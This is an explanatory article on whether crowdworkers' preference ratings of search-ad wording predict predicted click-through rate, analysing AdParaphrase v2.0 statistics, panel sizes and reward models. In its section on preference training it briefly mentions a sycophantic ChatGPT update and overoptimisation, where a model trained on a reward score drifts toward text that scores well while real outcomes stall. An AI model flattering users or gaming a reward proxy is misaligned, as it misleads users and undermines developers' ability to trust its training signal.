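# Do human preference ratings of generated text predict click-through rate and other outcomes?

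## What is being compared, and why might the two differ?

A human preference rating is a person's judgment that one version of a text is better than another. Advertisers, publishers and AI developers collect these ratings because they are cheap and quick to obtain, and people often assume that the preferred version will also do better with the public. In *AdParaphrase v2.0* (Murakami, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), ten people compared two search ads, translated here from Japanese: "Up to 50% discount on your first purchase" and "Get up to 50% off on your first purchase". Nine preferred the second, none preferred the first, and one had no preference. These ratings alone do not establish which ad would get more clicks.

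A text that nine of ten raters prefer may also get more clicks, but even when all ten agreed, the preferred text had the higher predicted click-through rate in only about 60% of pairs. Raters compare two texts side by side, whereas a searcher sees just one of them while looking for something else, and usually doesn't click.

### What the raters did

Raters are paid or asked to judge texts, and are usually not users who come across them in ordinary life. Murakami and colleagues recruited native Japanese speakers through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them 10 yen per task. Raters picked the more attractive of two ads, or chose "skip" if both made the same impression. The instructions suggested considering which ad they wanted to click on, and which was more memorable, more attractive, more eye-catching, easier to understand and easier to read. Only the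 first of these six criteria mentions clicking. A rater who found one ad easier to read and the other more tempting had to decide which mattered more, and the vote does not record that reasoning. The researchers shuffled the order of the two texts and included some identical pairs, for which "skip" was the only right answer, to catch raters who were not paying attention.

Each answer is a pairwise preference, a choice of the better of two texts. The panel size is the number of raters who judge each pair, which is ten here. The preferred text is the one with more votes, and the consensus level is the number of votes it received, which is nine for the discount ads. Because raters can skip a pair, the preferred text can have votes from less than half the panel. For example, if four raters pick one text, three pick the other and three skip, the consensus level is four.

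Raters sometimes agree by luck, so a raw percentage of agreement flatters them. Fleiss' kappa is a standard correction. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set out the calculation, which works by counting pairs of raters. Ten raters form 45 pairs. On the discount ads, the nine who chose the same text form 36 agreeing pairs, so the observed agreement on that item is 36/45, or 0.8 (counting "skip" as an answer of its own). Averaging this figure over all the items gives the observed agreement, *Po*. The agreement to expect by chance, *Pe*, comes from squaring each answer's overall share and adding up the squares. Kappa is then

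κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

Suppose that 40% of the answers in a dataset favour the text on the left, 40% favour the text on the right and 20% are skips. Then the agreement expected by chance, *Pe*, is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. If the observed agreement, *Po*, is 0.52, kappa is (0.52 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.25, meaning that the raters' agreement beyond chance was a quarter of the maximum possible. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

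Kappa is calculated without any data on clicks, so ten raters could agree on every pair, for a kappa of 1, and still pick the better-performing ad no more often than chance.

### What users do

Click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks an ad gets divided by the number of times it appears. Google's *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* help page gives the example of 5 clicks from 100 appearances, or 5%. Conversion rate (CVR) is the share of clicks that lead to an action such as a purchase or sign-up. Google's *Conversion rate* page gives the example of 50 conversions from 1,000 interactions, or 5%.

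Writers on advertising do not all use the same denominator for conversions. From here on, CVR means conversions per click. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, instead count conversions per appearance of the ad, which equals CTR multiplied by CVR. If both rates are 5%, 10,000 appearances bring 500 clicks and 25 conversions, so the per-appearance rate is 0.25%.

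In 1,000 appearances, the same ad would bring about 50 clicks but only two or three purchases, so a single extra buyer would raise the conversion rate by a third or a half. Jiang and colleagues at Meta regard conversions as the true goal of most advertising and CTR as a proxy, a measure used in place of the wanted one because it is cheaper or faster to get. They still used CTR because conversions are so sparse that their rate is far noisier.

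Two ads can have different CTRs for reasons other than their wording. One may have run on a busier day, or higher on the page. Other counts of what users do have the same problem. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) treats votes on question-and-answer sites as signals of engagement, not as direct measurements of preference, because exposure, traffic and timing all affect the count. The study partly corrects for this by ranking each answer only against other answers to the same question.

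An A/B test assigns users at random to see one version or the other, then compares what the two groups do. Randomisation balances everything else that could affect the result. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains that this leaves only the change between versions and random noise as explanations for a difference.

Running a live test on thousands of pairs of ads takes time and traffic, so companies also use statistical models to estimate CTR without showing the text to users. This estimate is called predicted click-through rate (pCTR). Google shows advertisers a similar estimate, an "expected clickthrough rate" for each keyword, which draws on the keyword's past performance. It computes a more accurate version in each auction, when someone searches. Murakami and colleagues took the pCTR for their dataset from an in-house model at CyberAgent,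 a Japanese advertising and internet company.

### How to score a match

With votes on one side and pCTR on the other, the comparison is easy to state. The match rate is the share of pairs in which the preferred text also has the better outcome. (Murakami and colleagues call it the alignment ratio.) Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | Votes for text A | Votes for text B | pCTR of A | pCTR of B | Match? |
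|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.4% | 2.1% | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 1.8% | 1.9% | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 3.0% | 3.6% | No |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.9% | 1.5% | Yes |

Three of the four match, so the match rate is 75%. Chance is 50%, because a coin flip would pick the text with the higher pCTR half the time, whatever the texts are like. A match rate well below 50% would still be useful, since an advertiser could run whichever ad the raters liked less.

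A match rate doesn't show how many clicks a wrong choice would lose, because it counts every pair equally. Pair 2 differs by a tenth of a percentage point and pair 4 by six tenths, yet each counts as one match. The measure also needs a lot of pairs. Choosing by coin toss would produce three or more matches out of four in 5 cases out of 16, so the 75% above is very weak evidence.

### From preference to lasting value

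Few advertisers care about predicted click-through rate (pCTR) for its own sake. Rater preference is used as a proxy for pCTR, pCTR for real clicks, clicks for conversions such as sales, and conversions for lasting value to the seller or the buyer. Any one of these measures can fail to predict the next, even if the others succeed.

Rater preference and predicted clicks clearly involve different situations. A rater reads two ads carefully because that is the job, while a user who is looking for something sees only one of them and may not read it.

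Predicted clicks can differ from real ones because of errors in the model. A model trained on past ads can misjudge wording it has rarely met, or rely on a feature that used to accompany clicks and no longer does. Murakami and colleagues describe pCTR as "a proxy for CTR". When raters prefer one ad and the model predicts more clicks for the other, the raters' choice may get more real clicks. A low match rate against pCTR is therefore a disagreement between two proxies, and real click data is needed to determine which is wrong.

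One text can have a higher click-through rate than another but lead to fewer conversions, because the wording affects who clicks as well as how many people do. Suppose two ads each appear 10,000 times. A vague, intriguing ad gets 500 clicks, and 2% of those visitors buy, for 10 sales. A plainer ad that states the price gets 300 clicks, but 5% of those visitors buy, for 15 sales.

Even a sale may be worth less than it appears. A purchase that the buyer later returns still counts as a conversion on the day, as does a subscription that the buyer cancels within the week. Google's advertising reports separate the number of conversions from their value, and according to Google's *Understand your conversion tracking data* page, advertisers must enter a value themselves for the value figure to be useful.

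The gap between what users do and what they value can be even wider. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to a post because it made them angry, click on something just to find out what it is, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. They proposed treating value as a hidden quantity and estimating the probability that a user values an item from everything the user did with it. This requires at least one behaviour whose meaning is fairly certain. On Twitter, they used the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody who presses it values the post. They chose not to judge their method by engagement figures, because they doubted that engagement reflects value.

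*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The paper models a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one forward-looking. If the current item appeals to the impulsive one, the user automatically continues to the next item; otherwise, the forward-looking one decides whether to stay. A longer session can therefore mean that the content has become more valuable or only that the impulsive side is making more of the decisions, and session length alone cannot distinguish the two. This ambiguity remains even though the platform in the model aims only to maximize the user's well-being. Some engagement is still a reliable sign of what the user wants, as when the guest finishes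 a bowl of salad.

Agreement falls quickly along such a chain. Suppose each link from rater preference to conversions points the right way in 80% of pairs, with independent errors. Raters would then agree with real clicks in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, where the last term covers cases in which two errors cancel. They would agree with conversions in about 61%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the same flashy feature misleads both the raters and the model, they will agree with each other more often than their accuracy justifies.

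### Preference training and reward models

The question has become more urgent because developers train language models on human preferences, while the companies that build products on those models judge them largely by what users do. Developers usually start with a model that has learned general language patterns from a large body of text, then train it to imitate good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request and say which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any text a single score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

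The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If texts A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of about 0.85 gives the higher-scoring text a 70% chance, matching a seven-to-three split among raters. This reduces all the reasons behind the votes to one number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists this among the weaknesses of preference data, along with the fact that preferences shift with context and framing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly describes reward models as "proxy objectives".

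Products built this way are then tested on users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes small A/B tests before a release, in which the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Usage patterns record users' behaviour rather than paid raters' judgments.

A reward model can learn from clicks instead of raters' judgments. Jiang and colleagues built their training pairs from old Facebook ads that differed only in their text, and marked the text with the higher CTR as preferred, in effect treating each click or failure to click as human feedback. Developers can thus choose whether a model learns from ratings or from an outcome such as clicks. This choice matters more in training than in picking between two finished ads, where trusting the raters can lead to a mistake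 only about that pair. Training pushes a language model toward whatever scores higher, including texts that score well for reasons no user would share. If training pushes far enough, the real outcome can stop improving or get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

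## How often do raters' preferences match predicted click-through rate?

Raters' preferences match predicted click-through rate (pCTR) somewhat more often than chance, and the match improves as the raters agree more with one another. The evidence comes mainly from AdParaphrase v2.0, the dataset that contains the two discount ads above. Murakami and colleagues compared raters' votes on its ad pairs with a model's pCTR predictions. When the raters were unanimous, their preference matched the prediction about 60% of the time. How much confidence this figure deserves depends on how the researchers made the pairs and on some details that they did not publish.

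### Pairs that say the same thing

One ad can beat another because it offers a bigger discount or because it words the same discount better. Murakami and colleagues wanted to study wording alone, so they required both texts in a pair to have the same content. They began with 16,365 ad titles from CAMERA, a public collection of Japanese search ads. Mita, Murakami and colleagues drew the collection from CyberAgent's advertising business in *Striking Gold in Advertising* (2024).

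Four open language models then rewrote every title, and crowdworkers rewrote a random 5,000 of them. Both had to make the ad more attractive, stay within 30 characters, and neither add nor remove information. Each prompt to a model also included one of 40 style instructions, chosen at random, such as "Use brackets" or "Make it a question". The models and the crowdworkers saw examples by professional ad writers from the same team's smaller, earlier dataset of 725 pairs, now called v1.0 (Murakami, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *AdParaphrase*).

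This produced 70,460 rewrites. Automatic rules removed those that ran over 30 characters, which ad platforms would refuse to show, and a much smaller number that changed a date or a price. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each of the remaining 22,337 rewrites meant the same as its original, and a majority said yes for 16,460. Language models wrote 82% of these. In a typical pair, translated here from Japanese, the original is "Cheap Hotel Reservations in Kumamoto" and the rewrite is "Hotel Reservations in Kumamoto [Affordable]".

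Ten raters compared the two texts in each pair, with the skip option, shuffled order and attention checks described earlier. That makes 164,600 votes, not counting the rejected answers of raters who failed an attention check.

Each pair therefore consisted of an ad that had run and a rewrite that had not. The rewrites had no click data, so the researchers had to rely on predicted clicks.

### How far the raters agreed

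Across all 16,460 pairs, Fleiss' kappa for the preference votes was 0.167, which counts as "slight" agreement on a widely used scale. If nobody had skipped and votes had split evenly between originals and rewrites overall, that kappa would mean that two randomly chosen raters picked the same ad 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Crowdworkers agreed much more on whether two texts meant the same thing (0.442) than on which was more attractive. In most pairs, the preferred text got only about five or six votes.

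Murakami and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.480, or "moderate" agreement, for the 3,570 pairs of texts in which at least eight of the ten raters chose the same text. This figure needs care because the researchers selected those pairs for agreement and then measured agreement on them. Eight raters who choose the same text form 28 of the 45 possible pairs of raters, so the selection alone guarantees an observed agreement of at least 62% on every pair of texts.

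Keeping only the pairs on which most raters agree would raise kappa even if the votes were random. If ten people decided every vote by tossing a coin, and nobody skipped, their kappa over the whole dataset would be about 0. Eight or more coins would land the same way in 11% of pairs, and kappa on those pairs alone would be about 0.36. The real raters' kappa of 0.480 is higher, but it doesn't measure how well people agree about ads.

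The v1.0 dataset has almost the same overall kappa, 0.161, but Murakami and colleagues set its cut-off at seven votes instead of eight, and kappa on the selected pairs was only 0.307. The lower cut-off probably explains much of the difference between 0.307 and 0.480.

The number of pairs that reached eight matching votes is better evidence of real agreement. Those 3,570 pairs are 21.7% of the dataset, twice the 11% that coin tosses would produce. The true excess is larger, because skips make eight matching votes less likely by chance. If raters skipped at random a fifth of the time and tossed a coin otherwise, only about 2.5% of pairs would reach eight. So an ad's wording influences which ad people prefer even when the content is the same, but on most pairs the influence is weak or differs from person to person.

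### What the raters liked

Murakami and colleagues tested 26 features, one at a time, on the 3,570 high-consensus pairs to find out which ones raters favored. For each feature, they kept only the pairs in which the two texts differed on it, then used a chi-square test to check whether the text with more of the feature won more often than it would if the feature made no difference. They report each effect size as φ = √(χ²/*N*), where χ² is the test statistic and *N* is the number of pairs. By convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

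The last column below converts these φ values to win rates, which are easier to understand. The favoured kind of text wins in roughly (1 + φ)/2 of the pairs when the original and the rewrite have the feature about equally often and also win about equally often. The column uses this approximation for every feature except length, for which the paper gives the counts.

| Raters favoured the text with | Pairs that differed | φ | Share of pairs it won |
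|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 1,667 | 0.907 | about 95% |
| More specific wording | 186 | 0.791 | about 90% |
| More characters | 2,925 | 0.497 | 74% |
| More nouns | 1,406 | 0.482 | about 74% |
| More kanji (Chinese characters) | 1,503 | 0.414 | about 71% |
| Greater fluency | 3,570 | 0.250 | about 63% |

Perplexity is the measure of fluency, and it is low when a language model assigns a high probability to the text. Brackets such as 【 】 are common in Japanese ads, where they set off a key phrase like "Official Site". When only one of the two texts had brackets and at least eight raters agreed, they almost always preferred the bracketed one. The number of adjectives made no detectable difference.

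These effects overlap. Adding a pair of brackets also adds two characters, so some of the apparent preference for longer ads may be a preference for brackets. The effect sizes also apply only to pairs on which raters agreed strongly, and will usually be smaller across all pairs. Consistent with this, v1.0 raters also favoured brackets, length, nouns and fluency, but the test statistics for that dataset give a φ of only 0.53 for brackets and 0.23 for length. v1.0 used a looser cut-off of seven votes, but it also had only 50 selected pairs that differed in brackets, and its texts came from other sources, including professional writers.

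In 47% of the 3,570 high-consensus pairs, only one text had brackets. The match rate at high consensus therefore partly measures whether the click model, like the raters, favors bracketed ads. A similar test on English ads, where brackets are less common, could easily give a different result, and Murakami and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other languages.

### Votes against predicted clicks

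To compare the votes with CyberAgent's pCTR scores, Murakami and colleagues grouped the pairs by consensus level, which is the number of votes the favourite received (six, seven and so on), and calculated the match rate within each group.

The match rate rose with the consensus level, reaching about 60% when all ten raters agreed. The paper plots the rates for the other levels without giving numbers. It also gives no match rate for the whole dataset, but the overall rate is almost certainly below 60%, because favourites with five or six votes were the most common and had a lower match rate.

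For an advertiser, doing ten points better than chance is useful if ratings cost little, but the click model's predictions still don't match the choice of a unanimous panel in two cases out of five. Murakami and colleagues suggest that 60% may be an upper limit on what following preferences can do for ad performance. They also write that the texts most raters preferred "achieved higher CTRs", which overstates the evidence, because the rewrites had no real CTR to compare and even the predicted rates favoured the preferred text only some of the time.

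The match rate expected by chance may not be exactly 50% here either. In the high-consensus pairs that differed in length, raters chose the original, the ad that had really run, 63% of the time. If the click model also gave the original the higher score in 63% of pairs, but its scores were otherwise unrelated to the raters' choices, the two would still match in about 53% of pairs (0.63 × 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.37). If the model scored the rewrite higher in most pairs, the baseline would fall below 50%. The paper does not report how often the model scored the original higher, so it is unclear how much of the ten-point difference from 50% comes from judging the wording of particular ads.

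### What the correlation of 0.946 measures

Murakami and colleagues describe the relationship between preferences and pCTR as strong, citing a Pearson correlation of 0.946. Pearson correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0.946 means that points on a graph lie close to a rising straight line. The match rate is 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion a reader could easily draw from this correlation, that raters' preferences predict pCTR almost perfectly.

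The 0.946 is the correlation between raters' consensus level and the match rate, which is how often their preferences match predicted click-through rate. It was calculated across groups of pairs, one for each consensus level, rather than across individual pairs. Consensus levels run from zero to ten, so the calculation has at most eleven points. The correlation shows that the match rate rises steadily with consensus, but not by how much.

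The invented match rates below make this concrete. All three rows have a correlation of 0.946 with the consensus level.

| Votes for the preferred text | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters nearly useless | 50% | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.7% | 51% |
| Raters slightly useful | 50% | 52% | 54% | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Unanimous raters always right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 65% | 85% | 100% |

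Multiplying every group's margin over 50% by the same positive number doesn't change the Pearson correlation. A panel whose unanimous choices match the pCTR ranking 51% of the time can therefore have the same high correlation as one whose unanimous choices always match it.

An advertiser choosing between two ads needs to know how strongly preference and pCTR correlate across individual pairs. Each pair can be given two scores. The first is +1 if the raters preferred the original and −1 if they preferred the rewrite, and the second is +1 if the original had the higher pCTR and −1 if the rewrite did. If each side wins about half the time on both measures, the correlation between the two scores is twice the match rate minus one, so a match rate of 60% gives a correlation of 0.2. The correlation would be lower still for the whole dataset, because most pairs have a less decisive vote. A correlation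 of 0.946 across groups is therefore compatible with one of 0.2 or less across pairs.

The 0.946 is evidence that votes and pCTR are related, since we wouldn't expect the match rate to rise steadily with consensus if they weren't. It also suggests that a lopsided vote should be trusted more than a narrow one.

### How uncertain is the 60%?

The paper and its appendices do not give error bars for the match rates or the number of pairs in each group. These omissions matter most for pairs with a unanimous favourite (ten of ten), because that group is likely to be small. If it had 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a 60% match rate would be about ten percentage points either way, and the true rate could be barely above chance. With 1,000 pairs, the margin would be about three points.

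The kappa of 0.480 limits how many pairs can have been unanimous, because unanimous pairs have perfect agreement and a large number of them would have pushed kappa higher. No more than roughly 1,000 of the 3,570 high-consensus pairs can have been unanimous, and the real number is probably several hundred. That would put the margin of error at around four to six points, or a little more because the pairs are not independent. The same original ad can appear in up to five pairs, once with each model's rewrite and once with a crowdworker's.

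According to the documentation by Murakami and colleagues, the public dataset lists the votes for each text and the number of skips, so anyone can count the pairs at each consensus level. But the dataset does not include the pCTR scores, so people without them cannot recompute the match rate, put error bars on it or check how the researchers handled pairs with a five-to-five vote, which have no preferred text.

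More seriously, the paper gives no figure for how well the click model predicts real clicks, let alone how well it ranks two ads that differ only in wording. It also does not report how far apart the two pCTRs usually were, although the match rate counts a near-tie the same as a wide gap. The paper's live tests on Google Ads do not supply this information because they compared whole groups of ads, and so they give no match rate for individual pairs.

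### The earlier comparison on CAMERA

In the CAMERA study, which predates both AdParaphrase datasets, Mita and colleagues described human preference as a "rough estimation" of performance measures such as click-through rate (CTR). They found ratings and predicted CTR "reasonably consistent". Murakami and colleagues collected ratings instead of click logs for AdParaphrase v1.0, partly because of this finding and partly because companies keep click logs confidential.

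This reassuring result comes from a small study by Mita and colleagues. Nine systems wrote ad titles for 100 search keywords, which gave 900 comparisons between a system's title and one written by a person. Three raters with experience of judging ads saw the keyword and said which title interested them more, or that the two were equal. Unlike in the AdParaphrase pairs, the two titles could contain quite different offers.

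The three raters in Mita and colleagues' study agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance, so the paper is wrong to call their agreement outstandingly high. All three agreed in 17% of comparisons, and at least two agreed in 84%. If they had chosen at random among the three possible answers, those figures would have been 11% and 78%.

Mita and colleagues measured performance by predicted click-through rate (pCTR), as in AdParaphrase v2.0, because running every title as a live ad was impractical. They used Kiwami Yosoku TD, a CyberAgent model that they say "aligns with CTR", though they don't say how closely. For each comparison, they divided the pCTR of the system's title by that of the human title. They then sorted the comparisons by this ratio and checked how often raters preferred the title with the higher pCTR.

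Raters' preferences matched the model's predictions more often when the model predicted fewer clicks for the system's title than for the human one. Mita and colleagues concluded that ratings are a useful guide while generated ads are still worse than human ones, but that advertisers should also measure real clicks once generated ads are as good.

That advice is sensible, but the pattern may only reflect a general preference for human titles. The raters preferred the human title to the output of most of the systems. Suppose they chose it in 70% of comparisons, regardless of which title had the higher pCTR. Their choices would then match the pCTR ranking 70% of the time when the human title had the higher pCTR, but only 30% of the time when the system's title did. This would produce the same kind of decline even if the raters' choices contained no information about clicks. The CAMERA result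 is therefore weak support for using ratings in place of click data, and the much larger v2.0 comparison is the better guide.

Mita and colleagues sorted their comparisons by the size of the predicted difference in clicks, while Murakami and colleagues sorted theirs by the strength of the vote. Sorting the v2.0 pairs both ways would show whether unanimous raters disagree with the model mainly on pairs with almost equal predicted rates, where the choice hardly affects predicted clicks, or also on pairs where the model predicts that the raters' choice would lose many clicks.

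## Does adding more raters improve the match?

Adding raters improves the match rate, but only up to the rate that a poll of everyone would reach. For the ads in AdParaphrase v2.0, that limit is probably no more than about two points above the rate for ten raters.

In the ad study, Murakami and colleagues showed every pair to a panel of ten. The match rate rose as the votes for the preferred text approached ten, but only the level of agreement varied, so this doesn't show that adding raters improves predictions. Asking fifty people about every pair is a different procedure from keeping only the pairs on which ten people agree, with a different effect and cost. The study has no data on larger panels, so their effect has to be worked out.

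### What a larger panel can fix

Imagine polling the whole population from which the raters come. On each pair, a majority would prefer one of the two texts. A panel is a small sample of that population, so its majority sometimes picks the other text by bad luck. Let *M* be the chance that the panel's majority and the population's majority pick the same text, and let *a* be the rate at which the population's majority picks the text with the better outcome. The panel can match the outcome either by agreeing with a population that is right or by disagreeing with one that is wrong. If the panel's bad luck has nothing to do with whether the population is right, then

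match rate = *M*·*a* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose that 60% of people prefer one text in every pair, and that the majority's choice has the better outcome 60% of the time (*a* = 0.6). A single rater sides with the majority 60% of the time, so the match rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The table gives match rates for larger panels, and for a second case in which 70% of people prefer one text and *a* is still 0.6.

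| Panel size | *M*, 60–40 split | Match rate | *M*, 70–30 split | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 70.0% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 53.0% | 78.4% | 55.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 54.7% | 90.1% | 58.0% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 56.9% | 98.3% | 59.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 60.0% |

The 70–30 columns are closer to the ad data. With that split, two randomly chosen raters agree 58% of the time, the rate implied by the ad raters' kappa of 0.167 if nobody skips. The row for nine raters also applies to the ad study's panels of ten, because a panel of ten that settles ties by coin toss is exactly as accurate as a panel of nine.

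Rearranging the formula gives the margin over chance:

match rate − ½ = (2*M* − 1)(*a* − ½)

Adding raters raises *M* towards 1 but doesn't change *a*. If the population's preferences had no relation to clicks, *a* would be 0.5, and even a panel of a million raters would match the click results only half the time. If people tended to prefer the text that gets fewer clicks, *a* would be below 0.5, and a larger panel would match the click results less often than a small one.

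Extra raters help less than the 60–40 example suggests, because the split varies across real pairs. Most of a panel's mistakes come on pairs that divide the population almost evenly. The majority's choice probably predicts clicks least well on those pairs, since the match rate in the ad study was lower for close votes. Correcting the panel's mistakes there therefore improves the match only a little.

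### Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree

Consensus filtering keeps the panel at ten raters and discards pairs on which too few of them agree. This raises the match rate partly because, in the pairs that remain, the panel's choice is less likely to differ from the population's by chance. If the population split 60–40 on every pair, a text with at least eight of the ten votes would be the population's favourite 93% of the time, and a unanimous choice would be 98% of the time. Without filtering, the panel's choice would be the population's favourite 73% of the time.

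The filter also selects pairs on which the population has a stronger preference. The majority's choice may predict clicks better on those pairs, which would make *a* higher. A larger panel cannot raise *a*, because it judges the same pairs. Filtering can therefore raise the match rate above the limit that a poll of everyone would reach on the full set.

When all ten raters agree, chance has almost no effect on the panel's choice. If *M* is 0.98 and the observed match rate is 60%, the formula gives *a* = 60.4%, so showing the same pairs to another thousand people would barely change the match rate. The 60% must therefore be explained by what people prefer or how the study measured the outcome, rather than by small panels.

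Only 22% of the ad pairs had at least eight of their ten votes for the same text, so keeping only those pairs requires about 46 votes for each pair kept. The share varied with the source of the rewrite, from 19.5% for the larger Llama-based model to 25.8% for crowdworkers.

Filtering also doesn't change which ad the raters favour in any pair, so an advertiser who must run one ad from every pair and always follows the raters gets the same clicks with or without the filter. The filter helps only if the advertiser does something different with the 78% of pairs that fail it, such as keeping the existing ad or running a live test for those pairs.

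### Ten out of ten is not everyone

A panel of raters can be unanimous even when the population is divided. If 90% of people prefer a text, ten raters will all choose it 35% of the time. That figure falls to 11% if 80% of people prefer it, and to 5% if 74% do. A unanimous vote by ten raters is therefore reasonable evidence that a clear majority prefers the text, but a quarter of the population could still disagree.

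Luck accounts for more of the unanimous verdicts in a large dataset, because moderately lopsided pairs can far outnumber extremely lopsided ones. If 1,000 pairs split the population 70–30 and 50 pairs split it 95–5, ten raters would be unanimous on about 28 of the thousand and 30 of the fifty. In nearly half of those unanimous pairs, three people in ten would prefer the other text. A fresh panel of ten would be unanimous on only about 19 of the 58 pairs.

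Murakami and colleagues warn that ten raters may not reflect a broader population, and they recommend collecting opinions from more people. Adding more raters of the same kind would mostly bring the votes closer to the true split. The researchers also note that all their raters were Japanese and that age and gender may affect preferences. Recruiting different kinds of people could raise or lower *a* itself.

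### How many raters are enough?

Studies of this question usually measure how many raters it takes for ratings to become stable, meaning that another group of similar people would give nearly the same answer. That is, they measure how quickly *M* approaches 1 as raters are added.

The number of raters a study needs depends on the task. DeBruine and Jones (2018) explain in *How many raters do I need?* that a study needs more raters when people differ a lot from one another, or when the things they are rating differ little. They draw small samples of raters from a large set of existing ratings and find the sample size at which the average ratings correlate well with those from a very large sample. Ads that say the same thing in different words need more raters because the two texts are deliberately similar.

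In *An efficient message evaluation protocol*, Kim and Cappella (2019) suggest about 25 ratings per health message as a fair balance between accuracy and cost. They reanalysed seven studies in which adult smokers judged the effectiveness of anti-smoking messages, including public service announcements and short written arguments. They found that a message's position in the sequence had little or no effect on its rating, so one person can judge several messages. The figure of 25 concerns how stable smokers' opinions of the messages are, and does not show that the top-rated messages made anyone quit.

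*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports a lower number for chatbot answers. The researchers had 94 people in the United States rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Some read the answers and others heard them in a synthetic voice. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. For one rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio, which counts as poor. Three or four raters gave moderate reliability. About nine gave 0.74 in text and 0.81 in audio, where 0.75 counts as good.

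A standard formula, known as Spearman–Brown, links these figures. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.24, reliability is 0.74 with nine raters and 0.89 with 25, so going from nine raters to 25 adds less than a third as much as going from one to nine. For the ad data, kappa can roughly stand in for *r*. Starting from a kappa of 0.167, reliability is 0.67 with ten raters and 0.83 with 25, and it takes 45 to reach 0.90. The ad panels were a little small by this standard, but the correlation between an average rating and an outcome grows only with the square root of reliability. Going from ten raters to infinitely many would therefore multiply that correlation by about 1.22, for instance raising it from 0.16 to 0.20.

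The right panel size also depends on how close the pair is. Broukhim and colleagues sorted their prompts by how differently an AI model scored the two answers. A single human rating picked the full panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts where the AI scores were furthest apart, but on only 49–52% where they were closest, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest asking two people about the wide-gap prompts and three about the rest, which they estimate would save about a third of the cost on the wide-gap prompts. This is sensible for predicting what a panel of nine would choose, but extra raters improve the match most on close pairs, where choosing the less popular text disappoints the fewest people.

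Rater equivalence measures how many human raters an AI judge can replace. It is the smallest number of human raters whose average correlates with the population's average as well as the AI's scores do. For *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 36 people rated how well ten kinds of ad would fit at 31 places in chatbot answers. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.66 with the average human rating. That was higher than 29 of the 36 people's correlations with the rest of the group, but GPT-5's rater equivalence was still only about two.

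Rater equivalence measures how well a judge replaces raters, which can differ greatly from how well it predicts clicks. In the 60–40 example, a perfect click predictor would agree with the population's majority on 60% of pairs, as often as one randomly chosen person does. Its rater equivalence would therefore be one when judged by agreement, even though its match rate with clicks would be 100%.

### More raters or more pairs?

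A researcher with money for 10,000 votes can ask one person about each of 10,000 pairs, or 25 people about each of 400. The better design depends on the purpose. To test whether preferences predict clicks at all, it is better to use more pairs with fewer raters. Suppose every pair has the 60–40 split and an *a* of 0.6. With one rater per pair, the expected match rate is 52% and its standard error is 0.5 points, so the result should be about four standard errors above chance. With 25 raters per pair, the expected match rate rises to 56.9%, but the standard error rises to 2.5 points, so the result should be only about 2.8 standard errors above chance.

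The advantage of rating more pairs with fewer raters each disappears when outcome data are scarce. Someone with click results for only 400 pairs can't get more by spending more on raters, and is better off using larger panels. Larger panels also suit an advertiser who has to choose well on each of a few important ads.

Published advice conflicts for similar reasons. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt in which labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results that favour more than ten raters per item. The paper's own simulations had mixed results. They used datasets with many ratings per item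 to find the smallest number of ratings that could reliably distinguish a simulated good AI model from a copy with 30% of its answers randomly altered.

When the researchers scored the models against the most common human answer, they needed 5,000 ratings for the safety of chatbot conversations, with 40 people rating each conversation. For the toxicity of social media comments, they needed 2,500 ratings, with one person rating each comment. Scoring against the full range of human answers usually took fewer ratings in total but more people per item.

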